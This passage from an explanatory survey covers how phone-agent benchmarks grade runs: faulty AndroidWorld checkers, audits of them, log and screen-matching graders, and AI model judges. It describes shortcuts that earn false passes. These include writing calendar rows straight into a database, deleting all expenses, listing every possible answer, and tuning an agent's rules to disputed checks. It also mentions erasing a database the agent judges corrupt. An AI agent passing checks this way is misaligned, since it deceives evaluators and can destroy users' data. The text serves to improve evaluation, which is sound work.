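If the calendar check is correct, a pass proves that Anna's call was in the database with the requested details when the checker read it, but not that the agent used the calendar app to put it there.

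An agent with database access can add a calendar event's row to the database by command, without opening the calendar app. The instructions in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* include a command for this kind of change. AndroidWorld also offers optional functions for sending texts and managing contacts directly, although its standard agents work mainly through the screen. A benchmark that measures how well agents operate apps should therefore state which commands agents may use, or a database edit will earn the same score as a correctly completed form.

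How the agent changes the stored data can matter to the user too. When a person saves an event in a calendar app, the app may also schedule a reminder or start copying the event to other devices. If the agent writes the event directly into the app's database, the app may do neither. In a message database, an added row could record a text that the phone never sent.

Direct access also makes it more important to check the whole table rather than one row. Under the same instructions, an agent that finds a database that appears corrupt should remove the file and its companion files, then recreate the tables. An agent that did this to the calendar without a backup would erase the team lunch and the dentist appointment. If it then added Anna's call, a check for that row alone would pass.

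## Errors in state checkers and how audits find them

A checker whose condition is wrong makes the same mistake every time it reads the same data. In 2026, several teams that build phone agents examined AndroidWorld tasks their agents kept failing and found that some of the failures were not the agents' fault. Wang and colleagues describe such tasks in *MAPLE*, as does Zhang in *ScopeAct*. Favreau and colleagues list faults they found while testing Minitap's agent. Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report* lists the checks that the app-automation tool's developers changed for their own test.

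All these teams were measuring their own agents, so they had good reason to look for correct work that a checker had rejected but little reason to look for wrong work it had accepted.

### Faults in AndroidWorld's checks

The faults fall into three groups. Some checks compare text too strictly, some set the wrong limit for a number, and some tasks generate an impossible or wrong condition.

| Group | Task | Fault | Reported by |
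|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Merge notes in Markor | The check looks for a file name without an extension, but Markor adds `.md` | Wang and colleagues, Zhang, Midscene |
| Text | Merge notes in Markor | The check accepts only one way of spacing the merged notes | Midscene |
| Text | Add a header to a note | The check requires extra line breaks at the end | Wang and colleagues |
| Text | Record audio under a given name | The name already ends in `.m4a`, and the check adds `.m4a` again | Zhang |
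| Text | Add recipes | The check rejects a quantity without its unit | Midscene |
| Text | Copy reimbursable expenses from a note | The check rejects descriptions copied exactly as written | All four |
| Limit | Set maximum brightness | The check requires 255, but Settings shows 100% from 249 upwards | Zhang |
| Limit | Set minimum brightness | The check requires 1, but Android's minimum is 0 | Midscene |
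| Condition | Delete recipes with a certain ingredient | The template can pick an ingredient that no recipe contains | Wang and colleagues |
| Condition | Delete recipes with a certain ingredient | For 8 of 120 ingredients, the check requires that nothing be deleted | Favreau and colleagues |
| Condition | Name the next calendar event | The expected event can already be over | Favreau and colleagues |

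The audio task is a simple example of text matched too strictly. If the request is to save a recording as `interview.m4a`, the check looks for `interview.m4a.m4a`, so a run that saves the file under the requested name would fail.

However, loosening a check can make it too lenient. Midscene's check accepts a recipe quantity without its unit, so "2" could pass in place of "2 cups". It still rejects wrong amounts and incompatible units, but someone following the recipe would need the unit.

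The brightness faults come from a mismatch between the stored value and the percentage shown on screen. Android can store any value up to 255, but Settings shows 100% for every value from 249 to 255. An agent that works through the screen could reasonably stop at 250. Zhang corrected only the fault at maximum brightness, and Midscene corrected only the one at minimum.

The ingredient fault is more serious because it can produce both kinds of error. The checker converts the recipes' directions to lower case before searching them, but leaves the ingredient as it is. If the ingredient were "Parmesan", it would not match "parmesan" in the directions, and the checker would find no recipes to delete. It would then fail an agent that deleted the right recipes and pass one that did nothing.

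That fault is also easy to miss because it affects only runs that draw one of the eight capitalised ingredients. If the template picks each of the 120 ingredients equally often, about 7% of runs are affected, and three runs with different seeds would all avoid the fault 81% of the time. None of the runs that Favreau and colleagues report drew a capitalised ingredient.

The calendar fault also depends on the random values. The template can pick 12:00am as the time of the "next" event. If that means the start of the current day, the event is already over when the agent begins.

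### How much the corrections change scores

To handle the faults, Wang and colleagues set tasks aside, Zhang accepted additional results, and Midscene changed both checks and set-up code.

| Audit | Templates affected | Original score | Score after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 13 set aside | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Zhang | 5 corrected | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Midscene | 11 with changed checks | Not reported | 93.1% |

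The largest gain comes from the audit that set tasks aside, and most of that gain is unrelated to checkers. Wang and colleagues report faulty validation in only 4 of the 13 tasks. Unstable software affected another three. The media player VLC hung on a loading screen in two, and in the third the emulator often froze just after the agent had deleted the right file.

The other six tasks are laborious. One asks for the total length of a playlist, but the music app shows a track's length only after the agent opens it. Another involves sports activities whose icons have no text labels, so the agent has to open each entry to learn its type. Wang and colleagues say these tasks treat a visual agent "like a backend SQL script". But many people would want to hand tedious work to an agent, so a benchmark without it would be easier than real use.

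The percentages correspond to 89 passes in 116 tasks and 87 in 103, so the audit removed two tasks that the agent had passed. Removing only the four tasks with faulty checks would have given a score of at most 79.5% (89 out of 112), so at least 5 of the 7.8 points gained come from removing unstable or laborious tasks.

The exclusions helped the team's own agent less than its closest rival, K²-Agent, which was trained for phone tasks. Both agents scored 76.7% on the full benchmark. K²-Agent had passed none of the 13 excluded tasks, so removing them raised its score to 86.4%, two points above the team's agent.

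Agents' results are also good evidence that all 13 tasks are possible. Midscene passed eight in its first round, seven without a listed change to the check. Minitap's later agent passed all 13 in each of its three runs with AndroidWorld's checker code unmodified. However, those runs had much looser limits and took place partly on adapted emulators and real phones.

Zhang's corrections had a smaller effect. A run passes if it satisfies either the original check or the corrected one, so a correction can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. With five templates and three seeds, the corrections could affect at most 15 of each agent's 348 runs. They changed between 0 and 12 results for each agent, with 6 for ScopeAct and 12 for Minitap's agent. ScopeAct's lead over Minitap's agent shrank from 5.2 points to 3.4, so here too the corrections helped a rival more than the auditor's own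 agent.

Midscene's 93.1% is harder to interpret because the report gives no score under the original checks. Its agent passed 108 of 116 tasks in the first round, including 9 of the 11 whose checks had changed. If all 9 passes depended on the changes, the agent would have scored 85.3% under the original checks. The changes probably raised the score by less than that, since some of those runs would have passed the original checks too.

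Midscene also repaired the set-up code. For example, its version waits for the expense app to create its database before adding test data, and confirms that incoming messages are visible before the agent starts. Such repairs are less open to dispute than loosening a check, because they don't change what counts as success.

Only two templates, the merged notes and the reimbursable expenses, appear in all three audits. Two "corrected" versions of AndroidWorld may therefore score tasks by different rules.

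### Why a perfect score doesn't settle the matter

Minitap's later agent passed every AndroidWorld task at least once in three runs. This shows that an agent can satisfy the checks, but not that the checks are correct, because an agent can also learn to produce the result that a faulty check accepts.

Several of the agent's rules match disputed checks. Under one rule, "a new line between blocks" means an empty line, which is relevant to the note-merging task. Under another, if a requested name includes a file extension, the saved name must end with that extension, whatever format label the app shows beside it. Favreau and colleagues developed such rules over 27 rounds of changes, using the same task templates with different seeds.

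In Zhang's tests, 12 of Minitap's 15 runs on the five disputed templates failed the original check but passed the corrected one. In Minitap's own tests, its later agent passed the original check in all 15 runs on those templates. The two sets of tests used different models and set-ups, so the new rules may explain only part of the improvement on the original check.

Unmodified checker code can also fail in a modified environment. On Minitap's cloud emulators, the clock app has one on-screen element labelled "Stopwatch", but a check for a paused stopwatch requires two, so all 24 early runs of that task failed, whatever the agent did. Favreau and colleagues moved the task to the standard emulator for their final test.

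### The dispute over reimbursable expenses

One task asks the agent to enter the reimbursable transactions from a Markor note into Pro Expense, an expense-tracking app. The set-up code marks these transactions by adding ". Reimbursable." to their descriptions, so a line in the note might read "Client lunch. Reimbursable." The checker passes the run only if the description in Pro Expense is "Client lunch".

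Wang et al. and Zhang say the check is wrong, and Midscene relaxed it. On their reading, the task is to copy records, so an agent that copies a description word for word has done it faithfully. The extra word might help an accountant who later reads the entry. The first version of Minitap's agent and its variants failed this task in all 24 runs.

Favreau and colleagues agree that copying the description as written always fails, but they treat the marker as an instruction about which transactions to enter, not as part of the description. If you ask an assistant to enter the highlighted lines of a list, you don't want the highlighting copied too. Their later agent has a rule to leave out such markers, and it passed the task in all three runs. They call the rule "borderline-general", conceding that it comes close to being written for this benchmark.

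Both readings are reasonable, so the check is too strict. Even if "Client lunch" is the better entry, few users would say an agent failed because it kept the word "Reimbursable". Zhang's correction accepts either version, which is the best solution while the request stays as it is. The writers could also put the marker in a separate column, so nobody could mistake it for part of the description.

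The marker isn't the task's only difficulty. Midscene's agent failed it in the first round even under the relaxed check.

### False passes are harder to find

The audits above mostly examined failures, where a false pass cannot show up, and Zhang's corrections could only add passes.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, the June 2026 study of agents that control a phone through commands alone, shows how easily such errors arise. In one of its 45 new task templates, the agent must delete all expenses under $1. The paper describes set-up code that creates about 20 larger expenses and three to five small ones, and a checker that then counts how many small ones remain. The run passes if none do, so an agent that deleted every expense in the app would also pass.

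One task asks which expenses are above the user's average spending. The check passes any reply that contains every correct name, so an agent could pass by listing all the expenses. Similarly, when the right answer to a task is 3, a reply of 13 would pass because it contains a 3.

The researchers had tested these checks with a reference solution, a known correct way to do the task, for each of the 45 templates, and all 45 passed. A reference solution tests only whether the checker accepts correct work. Testing whether it rejects wrong work requires running it on incorrect attempts.

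### Can a checker detect direct editing?

AndroidWorld's checkers grade the command-only agents in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* like any other agent. The best of them, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, scored 71.8%, compared with 69.3% for the best screen-based agent that the researchers ran.

How the agent changed the data often doesn't matter. In one example, the task is to delete a video. A screen-based agent takes seven steps through the file manager, while a command-based agent lists the folder, deletes the file and lists the folder again. The user gets the same result, so a test of whether the agent can complete tasks doesn't need to distinguish between the two methods.

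The method matters when the stored data only records something that should happen elsewhere. The study's instructions warn agents that changing a stored setting does not always change the running service. A database could therefore list Wi-Fi as off while it is still on. A checker should query the Wi-Fi service itself, because relying on the stored setting could produce a false pass. Similarly, a reviewer in the study advised that an agent must send a message in Mattermost, a workplace chat app, through the app's programming interface rather than adding it to the database.

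Direct access can also let an agent skip the skill that a task is meant to test. One task in MobileWorld, the harder benchmark, requires the agent to recognise a photo of a tiger and set it as a profile's header image. The file is called `tiger.jpg`, so an agent could choose it by name without looking at the picture. The researchers call a pass from the checker "necessary but not sufficient", and they left this task off their list of tasks solvable by command because the file name was only a coincidence.

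An agent that edits an Android database directly may leave a trace in the stored data, because direct writes to some databases can skip columns that the system normally fills in. But an agent that copies the format of existing rows closely enough would leave no such trace, so the log of its commands is better evidence. A benchmark meant to test use of the screen can also block direct edits, much as this study blocked commands for copying files on and off the phone.

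### How to audit a checker

A good audit gives the checker both correct and incorrect work and compares its verdicts with those of a careful person. For the call with Anna, the test runs might be:

| Test run | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Create the event as requested | Pass |
| Create it, with a full stop after the description | Pass |
| Do nothing | Fail |
| Create the event at 02:00 | Fail |
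| Create the event and delete the dentist appointment | Fail |
| Add the event to the database by command | Depends on the benchmark's rules |

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* describes a careful procedure for writing and reviewing reference solutions. An AI agent proposes a sequence of commands and tries it on a freshly reset phone, and a person reviews the result. The agent gets up to five attempts. Three outside reviewers then each repeat the solution and check that it computes its answer from the phone's data, without using the checker's code or a stored answer. A single rejection removes the task from the list of tasks solvable by command.

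This produced accepted solutions for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. The other 13 mostly involve pictures, drawing, recording or the camera. None of them is among the 13 that Wang and colleagues set aside, so even the disputed expense task has a reference solution that passes. But the AI agent received feedback from the checker after each attempt, so it could have found the version of the description that passes by trial and error. Someone who has never seen the checker's feedback should also try each task, because that person is more likely to produce the reasonable results that a strict check rejects.

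The AndroidWorld solutions in that study used a single seed, which is too few to find a fault like the one with capitalised ingredients. An auditor can test all 120 ingredients without an agent by running the set-up code for each one and comparing the expected deletions with the recipes that contain that ingredient.

A checker should fail a run in which the agent does nothing, unless the correct result is no change, as in AndroidWorld's "verify" tasks. An audit should also test the checker on wrong runs that use shortcuts an agent might take, such as deleting everything or listing every possible answer.

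People should then review real runs, starting with tasks that no agent passes. The expense and stopwatch faults both showed up as 24 failures in 24 runs. But most failures have other causes. Favreau and colleagues sorted 105 failed runs of a simple agent, using two AI models and a person to settle disagreements, and attributed only six to the environment or the checker. Reviewers also need to examine a sample of passes, preferably without knowing the checker's verdict.

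Finally, the auditors should publish each correction with the reason for it, and apply it to every agent's saved runs. Zhang did this for 11 agents and reported how many results changed. Reporting the score under both the original and the corrected checks lets readers compare it with older results, and lets anyone who disagrees with a correction see how much it affects the score.

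## Matching screens and events when stored data cannot be read

*AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark built on commercial apps, notes that the apps people use most give testers no way to inspect their internal state, so a grader can't check the data those apps store. The grader can still use what the phone shows and reports while the agent works, such as text on the screen, taps, log messages and the agent's own commands.

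Four benchmarks from 2024 each turned this kind of evidence into fixed rules in a different way. Newer benchmarks still use many of their techniques.

### The final screen and the tap on Save

In MobileAgentBench, Wang and colleagues set 100 tasks in ten simple open-source apps. One is to create a task called "Laundry" in a calendar app. The shortest route takes four actions: tap the add button, choose "task", type the name and tap Save. The run passes if the name field contains "Laundry" and the grader then receives a signal that the agent tapped Save.

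The grader needs that signal because the name field looks the same before the agent taps Save. The signal comes from a small extra app that the researchers install on the phone. It registers as an accessibility service, as screen readers do, so Android notifies it when a button responds to a tap or a new window opens. The extra app forwards the event to the computer running the test.

The signal proves that the button responded, but not that the app saved anything. If the app rejected the form or ran out of storage, the run could still pass. The benchmark could also wrongly fail an agent that saved in another way, such as by pressing the back button in an app that saves automatically. On pages with constant animation or video, the tool that reads the list of on-screen elements doesn't work.

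A grader that waits until the agent has stopped could close and reopen the app, then look for "Laundry" in the task list. Finding it there would be better evidence that the app had saved the task.

Wang and colleagues call their rates of late and early stops "false positive" and "false negative" rates, but neither rate measures how often the grader was wrong.

### System logs and element attributes

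Android and its apps write technical messages to a log, mainly for developers. *B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses this log to grade many of its 131 tasks. When the task is to create an alarm for 10:30 am, its success detector searches the log for a message that gives the next alarm time as 10:30:00. For other tasks, the detector checks an attribute of an on-screen element. When the task is to enter 17×23 in the calculator, it finds the element with the internal name `com.google.android.calculator:id/formula` and checks its text. The detector also reads settings and app data where it can.

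Internal names are useful because B-MoCA tests agents on phones with different languages, layouts and text sizes. A button's label may change from English to Korean while its internal name stays the same. But some rules depend on labels. One task in the photo editor Snapseed requires an element labelled "Portrait", so a correct run could fail if the app translates that word.

Log patterns are easy to make too loose. Several of B-MoCA's published rules would accept the wrong result:

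| Request | What the rule looks for | Wrong result that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 9 am alarm | A clock message containing "Removed alarm" | Deleting a different alarm |
| Decrease screen brightness | A message that brightness is changing manually | Increasing it |
| Increase alarm volume | A settings message containing "ALARM" | Decreasing it |
| Increase Wikipedia's text size to 180% | A stored text size of -5 | Decreasing it to 50% |

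The Wikipedia rule looks like a copying mistake, because another task with the same text size checks for a stored value of 8. If the program contains the same mistake, it also fails every agent that sets the size correctly.

App updates can also break a rule. If a new version of the clock app words its message differently, every correct run of that task will count as a failure until someone rewrites the rule.

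B-MoCA is still in use. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (September 2026) tested agents on 119 of B-MoCA's tasks and left out the 12 that use Instagram or Walmart.

### Screens that every correct run must reach

For LlamaTouch, Zhang and colleagues recorded a person completing each of 496 tasks. Annotators then marked the details that any successful run should show, which the paper calls essential states. When the task was to empty a Best Buy shopping cart, they marked the message "Your cart is empty" and other text identifying the cart page. The agent can take any route as long as the marked details appear in its trajectory in the right order.

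The grader first looks for a screen in the trajectory that shows the same page as the annotated screen, by comparing the names Android gives the two pages. If an app uses one name for several pages, the grader can also convert each page's contents into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Two pages match if the similarity between their lists is above 0.85, where 1 means identical.

It then compares the marked details on that page. Exact matching requires an element's attributes to be the same, including its type, its text and whether it is selected. Approximate matching accepts text with a similar meaning, such as "Excel" instead of "Microsoft Excel" in a search box. Annotators can also require the agent to make a certain tap, or to install or remove an app.

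The grader's agreement with people depends mostly on exact matching. Without it, the grader passed 87% of runs and agreed with people on only 19% of them all. Removing approximate matching instead lowered agreement from 94.9% to 93.3%.

That 94.9% is the full method's agreement with people across runs by four agents. It sounds high, but the agents failed nearly every task. A strict action-matching grader that passed no runs at all agreed with people 93.9% of the time. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

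| | People judged it done | People judged it not done |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaTouch passed it | 96 | 75 |
| LlamaTouch failed it | 25 | 1,778 |

LlamaTouch missed 25 of the 121 real successes (21%), and 75 of the 171 runs it marked as successful (44%) had failed. It still ranked the four agents in the same order as people did. On average, it gave them a success rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.1% from people.

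With the same error rates, LlamaTouch would underrate a strong agent. If it missed 21% of successes and passed 4% of failures, an agent that actually completed 80% of its tasks would score about 64%.

Some false fails come from relying on one recorded route. Suppose the task is to delete YouTube, and the annotator marks the tap on "Uninstall" as essential. If YouTube isn't on the phone, there is no button to tap, and an agent that correctly does nothing will fail. False passes can come from the starting state. If the task is to empty a shopping cart and the check looks for "Your cart is empty", an agent can pass without removing anything if the cart was already empty, so the set-up has to put something in it.

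LlamaTouch also can't grade apps whose pages are missing from Android's list of on-screen elements, which is common when an app displays web pages.

### Counting checkpoints

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile-Bench*, scored how many expected steps appeared in the record of the agent's actions. Their checkpoints are the apps the agent should open, key phrases it should tap or type, and commands it should use. They combine these in three ways:

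- **Sequential:** score = listed items found / all listed items
- **All-of:** score = 1 if every listed item is found, otherwise 0
- **Any-of:** score = 1 if at least one listed item is found, otherwise 0

The sequential formula doesn't test the order of the items, despite its name. The conditions can also be nested, as in one flight-booking task that requires a map app and either of two travel apps.

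The paper describes the final score as a weighted sum of the three, but its worked example simply counts checkpoints. The request is to search for flights from Beijing to Shanghai on 12 December:

| Checkpoint | Found in the agent's actions? |
|---|---|
| Travel app Ctrip | Yes |
| "Air ticket" | Yes |
| "Beijing" | Yes |
| "Shanghai" | Yes |
| "December 12th" | No |
| Command that opens the flight search | Yes |

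The run matches three of the four key phrases and scores 5/6, or 83%, overall. But the agent failed to change the date from 25 January and searched anyway, so the user would see flights for the wrong day. An agent that entered everything correctly but opened the flight search by tapping instead of using the command would also score 5/6.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that checkpoints measure the process and not the quality of the result. They also had GPT-4 judge whether each task was complete. On tasks involving several apps, their GPT-4 agent scored 53% on checkpoints but completed only 26.5% of them.

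*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful version of this approach. Its benchmark, RealMobile, has 100 tasks in 14 commercial apps on physical phones. Experts divided each task into sub-goals, usually three to six, and wrote rules that search the list of on-screen elements. Text recognition supplies words that the list leaves out, and short programs check whether the agent did things in the right order and carried information correctly between apps. Some serious errors, such as messaging the wrong person, reduce the score to zero.

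RealMobile also reports completed tasks separately from partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33% of tasks but reached an average of 56.7% of the sub-goals, because many runs were only partly successful.

Even these rules can fail to check the main thing a task asks for. One task is to find three songs on the social app Xiaohongshu and add them to "Favorites" in QQ Music. The published sub-goals check that the agent searched for the right three songs in QQ Music, but not that it added them, so an agent that stopped after searching could get full marks.

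### Records of tool calls

Some newer agents do part of their work without using the screen. In *PhoneHarness*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that can combine screen actions with commands on the phone and outside tools for email, web search and documents. Their system logs each tool call and its result, along with the screenshots and actions from any work on the screen.

The grader combines this log with other evidence. Depending on the task, it may check a phone setting, the contents of a file, whether a calendar event exists or who received an email. If the task is to look up a film's release date and email it to Anna, the grader could check the email record for the recipient and the message for the date.

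A logged call records what the agent asked a tool to do and what the tool returned. If the tool reports success but nothing changes on the phone, a grader that checks only the log will give a false pass. Li and colleagues found that some of the remaining failures involved a tool call whose effect on the phone was never confirmed. The grader should check the effect as well as the call whenever it can.

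A check that requires a particular tool call can fail an agent that completed the task, because the agents choose their own method. For example, an agent that sends the right email through the phone's mail app would fail a check that looks only for a call to the email tool.

This could also make comparisons between agents unfair. On 35 tasks where outside tools are useful, the PhoneHarness agent passed 74.3%, while the model Seed2.0-Pro without PhoneHarness passed 28.6%. Better tools probably explain much of the gap, but any check that requires a tool call would widen it.

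Li and colleagues list faulty checks among the possible causes of failed runs. They use 14 tasks in specially built apps, where they know the correct state, to test whether the agent system and its checks work together.

### How the methods compare

The ratings for app updates in this table are estimates based on how each method works:

| Method | Access needed | Sensitivity to app updates | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
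|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen and tap events (MobileAgentBench) | List of on-screen elements and an extra app on the phone | High | The agent taps Save, but the app saves nothing | The agent saves without tapping that button |
| Logs and element attributes (B-MoCA) | System logs, settings and the list of elements | High | A loose pattern matches the wrong change | An update changes the log message |
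| Required screens (LlamaTouch) | Screenshots and lists of elements from the whole run | Medium to high | The expected message was already there | A valid route skips a marked detail |
| Checkpoints (Mobile-Bench) | Record of the agent's actions | Medium | A high score hides one crucial mistake | The agent uses a different command |
| Tool-call records with other checks (PhoneHarness) | Tool logs, plus files and settings | Low for tool logs, higher for screen checks | The tool reports success, but nothing changes | The agent uses a different route |

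Rules for reading the screen remain a common fallback, as in AndroidWorld and the AnyAppBench tests by Tran and colleagues. For commercial apps, some researchers now use model judges instead of writing more rules. *OpenPhone* (2025), for example, used tasks from AndroidLab, which has rule-based grading, but had a language model judge the results from the step logs, final screenshots and agent's output. A model judge can also decide whether a run reached a required intermediate state, even if the wording or layout has changed.

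## Using AI models to judge recorded runs

Commercial apps hide their data and keep changing what they show. Suppose an agent is asked to find the cheapest hotel room in Beijing for the night of 27 December. Nobody can write the right answer in advance, because prices may change within the hour. A model judge can read the prices on the agent's screens and compare them with the agent's reply.

For *A3*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) first wrote a coded check for each of 201 tasks in 20 popular apps, such as Booking.com and YouTube Music, and tried each check on three correct runs and three wrong ones. A coded check can read a live price if it always appears in the same on-screen element. But every task needed a programmer who could foresee how a run might go, and a pop-up covering the result could make the check fail a correct run. The team therefore added model judges, which let people add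 tasks without writing code.

Some requests have no single correct result. The 350 tasks in *AndroidDaily* include "play something funny", which an agent could satisfy in thousands of ways.

Judges are also useful when the stored data is readable. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses open-source apps on emulators but still sends 90 of its 149 tasks to a judge. A checker can confirm that a drawing was saved, but it can't easily tell whether the drawing looks like the letter A.

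### What the judge sees

A judge gets the request and some part of the trajectory, which in the simplest version is only the last screen. Chai and colleagues give the model the final screenshot and the list of on-screen elements, tell it to check details such as whether an option is selected, and ask for a yes or a no, with yes counting as a pass. This works for a request like "Open the notification page of CNN", where the last screen shows everything that matters. It works less well for the call with Anna if the calendar returns to a month view after saving, because that view may not show the event's time or description.

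Another option is to give the judge every screen. Chai and colleagues merged all the screenshots into one image and found that this worked for runs with fewer than six screens. In longer runs, the image became so compressed that the model misinterpreted it or described things that weren't there. For example, if 36 screenshots are placed side by side in an image 2,000 pixels wide, each is only about 56 pixels wide, which is too narrow for a price to be legible.

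Text takes up less room than screenshots, but a list of actions alone doesn't show how the phone responded. *UI-Mem* (2026), a paper on training phone agents, describes a system that turns every screen and action into text and has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the run using only that text. The researchers found this significantly more accurate than having a model judge the images. However, the judge can't recover anything the descriptions leave out.

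### Confirming one state at a time

To handle longer runs, Chai and colleagues split each task into essential states, much like the marked details in LlamaTouch but written as plain sentences. For a request to search for a one-way flight from Beijing to Shanghai on 20 February for two adults, there are seven:

- The phone is in the Booking.com app.
- One-way flight is selected.
- The departure city is Beijing.
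- The arrival city is Shanghai.
- The departure date is 20 February.
- The number of adults is 2.
- Search results are on the screen.

The judge moves forward through the run, looking at a few consecutive screens at a time and listing the states they show. If the judge has confirmed all seven states by the end, the run passes. If it has confirmed five, the run fails but gets a partial score of 5/7.

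The combined list doesn't show whether the states were true at the same time. Suppose the agent sets the date to 20 February, then changes the arrival city, and the app resets the date to today. The judge has already confirmed the date from an earlier group of screens, so the run could pass with results for the wrong day. A better final state would be "Search results for 20 February are on the screen".

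Either a person or a model can write the list of states. Chai and colleagues checked 30 lists written by GPT-4o and found no mistakes. That is encouraging, but if one list in 20 were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no mistakes about a fifth of the time. A mistake in the list can cause a false pass if a state is missing, or a false fail if a state is unnecessary.

The judges gave every agent a higher score than the coded checks did. UI-TARS, the best agent in the study, scored 21.9% with the judge and 16.9% with the coded checks. On the 49 questions whose answer appeared on a single page, the coded checks passed none of its runs and the judge passed eight. Chai and colleagues attribute the difference to coded checks that required a particular final screen or order of actions, but the scores alone can't show which grader was right.

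The July 2026 version of *A3* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) centres its grading on essential states, which models confirm as the run progresses. It has 100 tasks in 20 online apps.

### Spending less on each run

Calling a large model for every screen is expensive, so a grader can filter the runs with a simple program first. The program extracts the text from the screenshots and searches for words that any successful run must show, such as the name of a hotel. Runs without those words fail immediately, and only the rest go to the model. This can save a lot when most runs fail, but if the program misreads the hotel's name, it will fail a correct run without sending it to the model.

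For tasks that span several apps, a grader can also split the trajectory wherever the agent switches apps and judge each part separately. The judge then has less to read at once, but it needs to carry information from one part to the next. For example, if the agent sees a price of $48 in a shopping app and writes $84 in a note, each part can look correct by itself.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemGUI-Bench*, also start with a cheap step, but theirs can only pass runs, not fail them. Their benchmark tests whether agents remember information, so its 128 tasks are long. They take 36 steps on average, and 78% of them involve moving information between apps. One asks the agent to look up apartments, find a company's address, work out the commute and record the results in a notes app. The grading has three stages:

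1. A judge reads the request, the list of actions and the last three screenshots. It passes the run only if this evidence leaves no doubt that the agent did everything. All other runs go to the next stage.
2. A model compares the screens before and after each action and writes a description of the step. A judge reads these descriptions along with the last three screenshots. It can pass the run, fail it, or list the earlier screenshots it needs to see.
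3. Another judge gets those screenshots, stitched into one image, together with the descriptions. It has to decide between pass and fail.

Showing the judge only the screenshots it selects avoids the overcrowded image that Chai and colleagues ran into, and it also saves money. With a cheaper model writing the descriptions and a stronger one judging, grading cost about 7 cents per run, or roughly $9 for one run of each of the 128 tasks.

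The second stage depends on the descriptions, though. Suppose an apartment's rent is $1,650, and the agent writes $1,560 in its notes. If the model describing the steps also writes $1,560, the description matches the notes, and the judge has no reason to request the screenshot. The judge's instructions warn that descriptions may be incomplete, but that doesn't help much when a description contains a plausible wrong number.

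### Giving the judge a written guideline

When a request is open-ended, the judge has to decide what counts as success, so *AndroidDaily* gives it a written guideline for each task. The guideline lists obligations (what the agent must do), quality criteria (what a good reply or other result looks like) and prohibitions (what the agent must not do, such as paying for something the user only asked to preview).

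The judge first goes through the trajectory one step at a time and takes notes, because a decisive detail, such as a price comparison, may appear only on a screen in the middle of the run. It records what the agent did, which facts the screens confirm, which item the agent selected and whether anything blocked its progress. It leaves out steps that add nothing. It then compares the notes with each part of the guideline and combines the results into a pass or a fail. If the agent never resolved something that blocked it, the run can fail even when the obligations appear to be met.

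Here is an invented example with the same structure. The request is to compare the price of a 500 g bag of a certain coffee in two shopping apps, put the cheaper one in the basket and report both prices, without ordering. The guideline might be:

- **Obligations:** find the 500 g bag in both apps, and put one bag in the basket of the cheaper app.
- **Quality:** report both prices and say which app is cheaper.
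- **Prohibition:** do not place an order.

The agent's run goes like this:

| What the agent does | What the screen shows | What the judge should note |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the coffee's page in the first app | 500 g, $12.40 | The first price is $12.40 for 500 g |
| Opens the same coffee in the second app | $7.90, with "250 g" in small grey text | The size is wrong |
| Taps "Add to basket" | "Added", then a basket icon with the number 1 | A 250 g bag is in the basket |
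| Reports that the second app is cheaper, at $7.90 | The same page | The agent compared two different sizes |

The run should fail because the agent never found the 500 g bag in the second app, even though it placed no order and its reply looks like a good answer. The verdict depends on one line of small text. If the judge misses that line, the notes will list $7.90 as the price of the right bag, and everything the agent does afterwards will look correct.

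This kind of guideline can still leave ambiguity, although the AndroidDaily paper says that it "effectively eliminates subjective ambiguity". If the second app sold only 250 g bags, the guideline above wouldn't settle whether two of them would be acceptable. Someone has to foresee such cases, just as the writer of a coded check does, although adding a sentence to a guideline is easier than rewriting a program.

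### Checkers for state, judges for meaning

VenusBench-Mobile uses each kind of grader where it works best. Checkers read the phone's stored data for 59 tasks, and a judge handles the 90 that depend on meaning or appearance. The judge is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, an openly available model, and it has seven sets of instructions for different kinds of task:

| Task | What the judge compares | One of its rules |
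|---|---|---|
| Find a fact | The agent's reply and a reference answer | Reject anything beyond the reference answer |
| Explain how to use an app | The reply and a reference explanation | Accept a reply that covers most of the facts |
| Recognise an impossible request | The reply and a reference refusal | Reject a claim of success |
| Find a page in an app | The last screenshot and a reference screenshot | Ignore the clock, battery level and pop-ups |
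| Find or pause a video | The last screenshot and the request | Check that the key elements are present |
| Make a drawing | The finished drawing and the request | Check shapes, colours and number of items |
| Edit a picture | The edited picture and the request | An erased area must be pure white |

The rule for facts stops an agent from passing by listing every possible answer, which some coded checks allow. When the right answer is the app Pro Expense, the judge should accept "Expense" but reject "Pro Expense, Markor and Calendar".

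The rule for judging explanations is lenient about omissions but strict about additions. When the task is to describe an app's functions, the judge must reject any function that isn't in the reference. If the person who wrote the reference overlooked a real function, an agent that included it would fail.

For the first three kinds of task, the judge reads only text and sees none of the agent's screens. One impossible request is to change a timer app's colour theme to black, which the app doesn't offer. The judge should reject an agent that claims to have made the change. But an agent that guessed that black was unavailable without opening the app would pass, as would one that tried several other colours and left the app in bright red before giving up.

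The rules for images have similar trade-offs. Telling the judge to ignore small differences between screenshots prevents a false fail when the clock shows a different time. It could also cause a false pass if an app's pages for adding and editing an expense look nearly the same. The "pure white" rule is easy to apply, but it would fail a run in which the agent neatly erased an object from a pale blue background.

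The same Qwen model was also an agent in the study and solved only 8.7% of the tasks. It could still judge well, since recognising a circled banana is easier than circling one, but it may miss the same details as a judge that it misses as an agent.

### When no screenshot shows the result

Suppose an agent correctly fills in the form for the call with Anna and taps Save. The calendar returns to a month view that doesn't show the event's details, and the agent stops there. Every action makes sense, but no screenshot shows the saved event.

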